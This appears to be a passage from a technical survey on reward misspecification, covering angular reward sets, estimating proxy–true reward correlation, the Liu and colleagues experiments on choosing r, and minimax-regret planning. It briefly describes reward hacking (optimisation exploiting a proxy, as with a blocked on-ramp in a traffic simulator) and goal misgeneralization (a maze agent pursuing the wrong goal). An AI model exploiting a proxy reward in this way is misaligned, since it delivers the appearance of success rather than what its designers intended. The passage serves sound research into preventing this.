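The set most similar to the angular set comes from operations research. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) consider a decision-maker who sees what an expert chose in past problems but never the payoffs. In a medical example, a senior doctor later states which treatment would have been right. The expert minimises ⟨c, f(x)⟩, where f(x) lists known features of action x and c is an unknown cost vector of length 1. The cost vectors consistent with the data again form a cone with flat sides, here restricted to the unit sphere.

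Suppose the true cost vector c has length 1, and the decision-maker acts as if the costs were ĉ, also of length 1, at an angle θ to c. Suppose also that the features of any two actions differ by a vector of length at most 1. For angles up to 90 degrees, the regret is at most sin θ, because only the part of c perpendicular to ĉ can cause regret, as with the loss from optimising a proxy. Some decision problems attain this bound. At larger angles, the regret can reach 1, the maximum.

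The decision-maker should therefore choose the guess that minimises the largest angle to any consistent cost vector. This guess, the circumcentre, is the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains the set. The cone's half-angle α is the uncertainty angle. Besbes and colleagues prove that choosing the circumcentre guarantees a regret of at most sin α when α is below 90 degrees. They also prove that, for every such α, there are sets for which no method can guarantee less.

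In the three-action example, the set of rewards consistent with the full ranking has circumcentre (1, 0, −1) and an uncertainty angle of 30 degrees, which limits regret to 0.50 in these units. A guess at the edge of that set, such as (2, −1, −1), could be 60 degrees from the true reward, with a regret of up to 0.87. If the expert has shown only that the first action is best, the circumcentre is (2, −1, −1), and 0.87 is the lowest regret bound that any guess can guarantee.

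The circumcentre thus provides the proxy and the angle that an angular set otherwise takes as given. Besbes and colleagues optimise for the circumcentre as if it were the true cost vector, because their adversary also chooses the next decision problem. But when the environment is known, a planner can do better by hedging, as the minimax-regret policy does in the three-action example at 33 degrees.

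The circumcentre is the best guess for one decision, but it can be a poor choice for a long series of them. It may lie on the boundary of the set of consistent cost vectors. An adversary can then pose a problem in which two actions nearly tie under the circumcentre but differ considerably under the true costs. The decision-maker suffers substantial regret, yet the expert's answer rules out only a small part of the set. The adversary can therefore do this repeatedly, and total regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions T.

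Besbes and colleagues solve this by enclosing the set in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and using the cone's axis as the guess. The axis lies well inside the cone, so any high-regret mistake also yields useful information. With d features, total regret then grows at most in proportion to d⁴ log T, whereas earlier bounds were proportional to √T. The bounds scale with the length of the true cost vector, so nobody needs to know that length in advance. They require an expert who always chooses optimally, because one mistaken choice could permanently exclude the true cost vector from the set.

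## Choosing the size of the angle

If reliable comparisons determine a set of rewards, the narrowest cone around that set gives both a proxy and an angle. A designer who starts from a handwritten proxy has to justify the angle another way. The most direct evidence is a sample of state-action pairs whose true rewards someone can state, even if each label is hard to obtain.

### Estimating the correlation from labelled pairs

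Liu and colleagues suggest computing the sample correlation r̂ between the proxy and the true reward on such pairs, forming a confidence interval with Fisher's z-transformation, and planning with the lower limit. The transformation is

z = ½ ln[(1 + r̂)/(1 − r̂)].

If the n pairs are independent and the two rewards are roughly jointly normal, z is close to normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). A 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and converting its ends back into correlations gives the interval for the correlation.

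With 100 pairs and a sample correlation of 0.8, z is 1.099 and its standard error is 0.102. The interval for z runs from 0.900 to 1.298, so the interval for r runs from 0.72 to 0.86. The point estimate corresponds to an angle of 37°, but a cautious planner would use 44°. More labels narrow the gap slowly:

| Labelled pairs, with r̂ = 0.8 | 95% interval for r | Angle at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
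| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 70° |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 56° |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 44° |
| 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 39° |

Liu and colleagues also mention setting both a lower and an upper limit on r. If the lower limit is positive, the upper limit makes no difference to a maximin planner, because the adversary picks the largest permitted angle against any policy that raises the proxy return.

The pairs should come from the reference policy's occupancy measure. One can draw a pair by running the policy for a random number of steps, stopping at step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, and keeping only the last pair. Labelling every step of a single run is easier, but neighbouring steps resemble each other. If both rewards have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, 100 consecutive pairs carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. The correct lower limit is then about 0.34, while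 the formula with n = 100 gives 0.72.

Extreme rewards cause a different problem, because a few pairs can strongly affect the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on ordinary pairs, but 1% of pairs are disasters with a true reward 20 standard deviations below average, and the proxy scores them like ordinary pairs. The correlation over all pairs is only 0.36, an angle of 69°. Yet a sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no disasters, and the estimated angle would then probably be near 37°. Extreme pairs can also inflate the correlation. If the proxy scores the disasters as low as the true reward does, but has a correlation of only 0.3 with the true reward elsewhere, the overall correlation is 0.86. A sample from the reference policy also cannot reveal errors on pairs that the policy never visits.

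Errors in the labels usually make the estimate more conservative. If an expert's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the proxy, a sample correlation of 0.8 implies a true correlation of about 0.89. But if the expert misses the same things the proxy omits, the sample correlation will be too high.

For a learned reward, prediction error on fresh data also bounds the angle. If the mean squared error is a share e of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least √(1 − e), so sin²θ is at most e. An error of at most 25% of the variance therefore guarantees an angle of at most 30°, and an error of at most 3% guarantees an angle of at most 10°. This supports the view of Laidlaw and colleagues that a learned reward should correlate with the true reward if it generalises well to new data from the reference policy.

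#### A high correlation can hide a large angle in D

The correlation between the entries of two rewards does not estimate the angle between them in D, the space of differences between occupancy measures. Suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two states whatever it does. The first state contributes 10 more to the reward than the second, and in each state one action adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. A proxy that has the correct state contributions but swaps those of the two actions has a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward under a uniform policy, because the difference between the states accounts for most of the variance. However, the angle between the two rewards in D is 180°.

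The method of Liu and colleagues remains valid here because its penalty uses the same weighting as the correlation, and the method would keep the reference policy. But a designer who put arccos 0.92 = 23° into the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues would have no protection, because that rule requires labels for the projected rewards. The expert could instead score whole policies, since shaping cancels when one compares returns. The correlation of returns equals the cosine of the angle in D if the policies' occupancy measures vary equally in every direction of D.

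### The cost of a wrong bound

If the true angle exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer applies, but the policy may still be safe. A policy whose change in occupancy is at an angle ψ to the proxy improves on the reference policy under every reward within 90° − ψ. The designer can calculate this limit without knowing θ. In terms of correlation, the policy is safe if

r ≥ √(1 − g²/χ²),

where g is its gain in proxy return in standard deviations and χ² measures its departure from the reference policy's visits. With g = 1 and χ² = 4, r has to be at least 0.87. The sample of 100 pairs above does not establish that. It would support a policy whose ratio g/√χ² is at least 0.70.

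In the three-action example, a planner with a bound of 25° takes the first action alone, which is safe up to 60°. If the true angle is 75°, this policy can do 0.30 worse than the reference policy, whereas the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) would have guaranteed a gain of 0.17. A bound that is too loose can also reduce the gain. If the proxy is exactly right but the planner allows for 45°, it chooses the mixture and gains 0.67 instead of 1. Any bound between 30° and 90° gives the same mixture, so the sample interval of 31° to 44° is narrow enough to determine the policy here.

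The guarantee shrinks quickly as r falls. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their lower bound on the improvement, in standard deviations of true reward, is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². This factor is 0.63 at r = 0.9, 0.27 at r = 0.5 and 0.05 at r = 0.1. The exact worst-case improvement has a higher upper bound, r√χ², but a planner with r = 0.1 can still guarantee very little. With early stopping, a loose angle ends training sooner and so forgoes more of the true reward.

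### What happened when researchers varied r

Liu and colleagues trained policies against the worst reward with correlation r for nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. They report this search over r for four simulated tasks: traffic control, choosing lockdown levels in a pandemic, giving insulin to patients with diabetes (Glucose), and watering tomatoes in a grid world where the proxy gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler (Tomato). They also selected r = 0.4 for a language model trained with RLHF.

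| Task | Selected r | r with the best worst-case score | r with the highest true reward | Values of r that beat the reference policy on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The useful range varies by task and is narrow in Traffic. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4, when nothing is known about r, but in Pandemic and Glucose both values produced policies that earned less true reward than the reference policy.

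For two tasks, they also scored each policy under values of r other than the one used in training. Each score is the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of reward. The scores omit pairs that the reference policy never visited.

| Tomato: r in training | Score at r = 0.1 | Score at r = 0.4 | Score at r = 0.7 | Score at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
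| 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 |
| 0.4 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 |
| 0.9 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 |

| Traffic: r in training | Score at r = 0.1 | Score at r = 0.3 | Score at r = 0.5 | Score at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2,795 | −268 | −82 | −22 |
| 0.5 | −77,100 | −19,500 | −6,168 | −1,350 |
| 0.9 | −301,000 | −95,100 | −27,300 | −9,330 |

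With exact optimisation, the policy trained for a given r would have the best score at that r. But at r = 0.5, the Traffic policy trained for 0.5 scores −6,168, while the one trained for 0.3 scores −82. Every score is negative, although the reference policy would score 0. The training procedure therefore fell well short of the maximin policy, and the tables show how r affects this procedure more than they show how much a mistaken belief about r lowers the score. A very small r should keep a planner close to the reference policy, but the Tomato policy trained for 0.1 earned a true reward of 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy.

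#### When a smaller r gives a better worst case

In both tables the scores rise with the r used for evaluation. Liu and colleagues point out that this holds only because the policies have a higher expected proxy return than the reference policy. The worst-case improvement is rg − √(1 − r²) · b, where b = √(χ² − g²) is the movement across the proxy. For a policy with g = −3 and b = 4, it falls from about −4.3 at r = 0.1 to −5 at r = 0.6.

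This happens because their set contains only rewards whose correlation is exactly r, so the set for 0.1 does not include the set for 0.6. One reward with a correlation of 0.6 points directly against this policy's change in occupancy, but no reward with a correlation of 0.1 does. If the set instead contains all rewards with a correlation of at least r, lowering r can only add rewards, so the worst case never improves.

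#### Selecting r by its worst-case score

Liu and colleagues say they chose the r whose policy had the best worst-case return, with each policy scored at its own r. This rule doesn't use the true reward, but it compares scores from tests of different difficulty. With an exact optimiser, the best achievable score never falls as r rises, so the rule would choose the largest r on the list, which places the most trust in the proxy. It chose smaller values in some tasks only because training worked badly at larger ones. In Tomato, the rule would have selected 0.2, but Liu and colleagues report choosing 0.4, the value with the highest true reward.

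Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to tune their penalty, which a designer cannot do in practice. In most tasks, their coefficients ranged from 1 to 0.01 standard deviations of the proxy, equivalent to angles from 90° to 0.6°. Neither selection procedure provides evidence that the true reward lies within the chosen angle. A designer could use the search to find settings at which training works, but would still need labels to justify the bound on the angle.

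### Angles in many dimensions

Intuition about angles in the plane is a poor guide to larger problems. Random vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular when d is large, because the cosine between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 100 states and 4 actions, D has 300 dimensions, and 95% of random directions are between 83° and 97° from the proxy. Only about one direction in 10²⁰ is within 60° (a correlation of at least 0.5), compared with one in three in the three-action example. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that the proxy is related to the true reward.

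Of all directions within 60° of the proxy, about 95% are between 59° and 60° away, so almost every reward in the angular set is nearly as far from the proxy as the bound allows. But these errors point in all directions perpendicular to the proxy, and few of them do much harm to any particular policy. An error in a random direction typically changes a policy's return by about 6% of the worst-case penalty.

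This leads to the objection that the planner is guarding against an extremely unlikely coincidence, because the angular set treats every direction across the proxy as equally possible. The objection would hold if proxies' errors were random, and the rarity of the coincidence may explain why most of the drops that Karwowski and colleagues observed with random proxies were small. But designers' errors are more structured, and the worst case matters because optimisation can exploit differences between the proxy and the true reward, as it did with the blocked on-ramp in the traffic simulator.

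If the errors have structure, though, the set should reflect it. If the designer knows that the true reward and the proxy are both weighted sums of the same features, the adversary can use only directions in the span of those features. The penalty then falls from L sin θ · ‖x⊥‖ to L sin θ · ‖Px⊥‖, where P projects onto that span. Changes in behaviour that affect none of the features no longer add to a policy's penalty.

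Liu and colleagues implement this idea with non-negative feature weights. Across rewards built from the proxy's features, their feature-based policies had worst-case improvements of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. When the test instead used the features of the true reward, which included commute time in Traffic and political cost in Pandemic, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A feature list therefore removes part of the uncertainty about the angle by assuming that the list omits nothing important. The researchers did not attempt to choose features for Glucose because they lacked the medical knowledge.

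### Does a small reward error predict a good policy?

Fluri and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a learned reward can have a low training error and still lead to high regret. For example, an average error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1 on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, and a policy trained on the learned reward may visit that pair all the time.

According to more recent theory, errors of the same size can also have opposite effects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how policy gradients move probability between a language model's possible answers. In the simplest case, an answer's log-weight grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common answer with a fairly good reward can therefore gain nearly all the probability before a rare, better answer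 gains any, and training then stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

A proxy that gives the mediocre answer a low reward avoids the delay. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and training is faster when the proxy lowers the 0.8 to −1. With eight other answers, this change puts the proxy 45° from the true reward. Swapping the proxy and the true reward leaves the angle unchanged, as it would any symmetric measure of distance. But the error is now harmful, because the proxy gives 0.8 to an answer whose true reward is −1, and training stalls at that answer.

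Shang and colleagues also identify two kinds of error that usually do little harm. The first is error on answers whose proxy reward is below the initial average, since these answers generally do not gain probability. The second is error on answers that are very unlikely at the start. Their bound for the second kind requires an initial probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it gives no assurance about long training.

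The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple form of policy and exact gradients, but the researchers also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They used a separate reward model to simulate the true reward. Reward models are usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which they score the preferred answer highest. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4. Adjusting the measure for harmless errors usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4. For some models the correlation was negative.

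The angular guarantee applies to a given policy, however the designer found it, so these results about which policies training reaches do not refute it. They are, however, a reason not to use a small angle or a high accuracy score to predict how well ordinary training on the proxy will turn out.

### Minimising regret over an unknown correlation

A designer who has only a range for r can plan for its lowest value, which may be needlessly cautious. Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that they have not yet tested. Let J_r(π) be the worst-case return of a policy at correlation r. The planner solves

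min_π max_r [ max_{π′} J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ],

so it compares each policy with the one it would have chosen if it had known r.

In the three-action example, suppose the angle can be anywhere from 0° to 75°. Planning for 75° gives the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0), which falls 0.33 short of the best worst case if the angle is 0°. Planning for 0° gives the first action alone, which falls 0.47 short if the angle is 75°. The minimax-regret policy takes the first action about 80% of the time and the second 20%, and never falls more than 0.20 short. This result depends on the range chosen, because minimax regret treats every angle in it equally, however implausible.

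Liu and colleagues cite as a precedent *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that learn the wrong goal. One example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner gets almost the maximum return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and at most 1% of training mazes distinguish the two goals, a policy within 0.01 of the best average return may still pursue the corner. If 90% of later mazes distinguish the goals, and the policy can lose more than 0.5 in each of them, it can lose more than 0.45 on average. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax-regret optimum loses at most 0.01 under any distribution of the same mazes, because otherwise an adversary would have chosen the mazes where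 it fails. In their experiments, training methods based on regret were better than ordinary training at preventing agents from learning the wrong goal, though not always.

The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to an unknown r. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent sees which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them and the smallest possible regret is zero. An agent that never observes the true reward cannot see r, and in the three-action example some regret is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a weaker bound for agents with partial information, which allows for this regret. They also assume a reliable signal of the true reward in the mazes that matter, which the designer of a proxy lacks.

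Their work suggests training on many sampled values of r and concentrating on those where the current policy has the most regret. With the closed form for the worst reward, evaluating J_r takes little computation once one knows how often the policy visits each pair, but Liu and colleagues name estimating these frequencies as the main obstacle. Measuring regret also requires a nearly optimal policy for each r as a benchmark, and their Traffic policies were far from optimal even at the values of r they were trained on.
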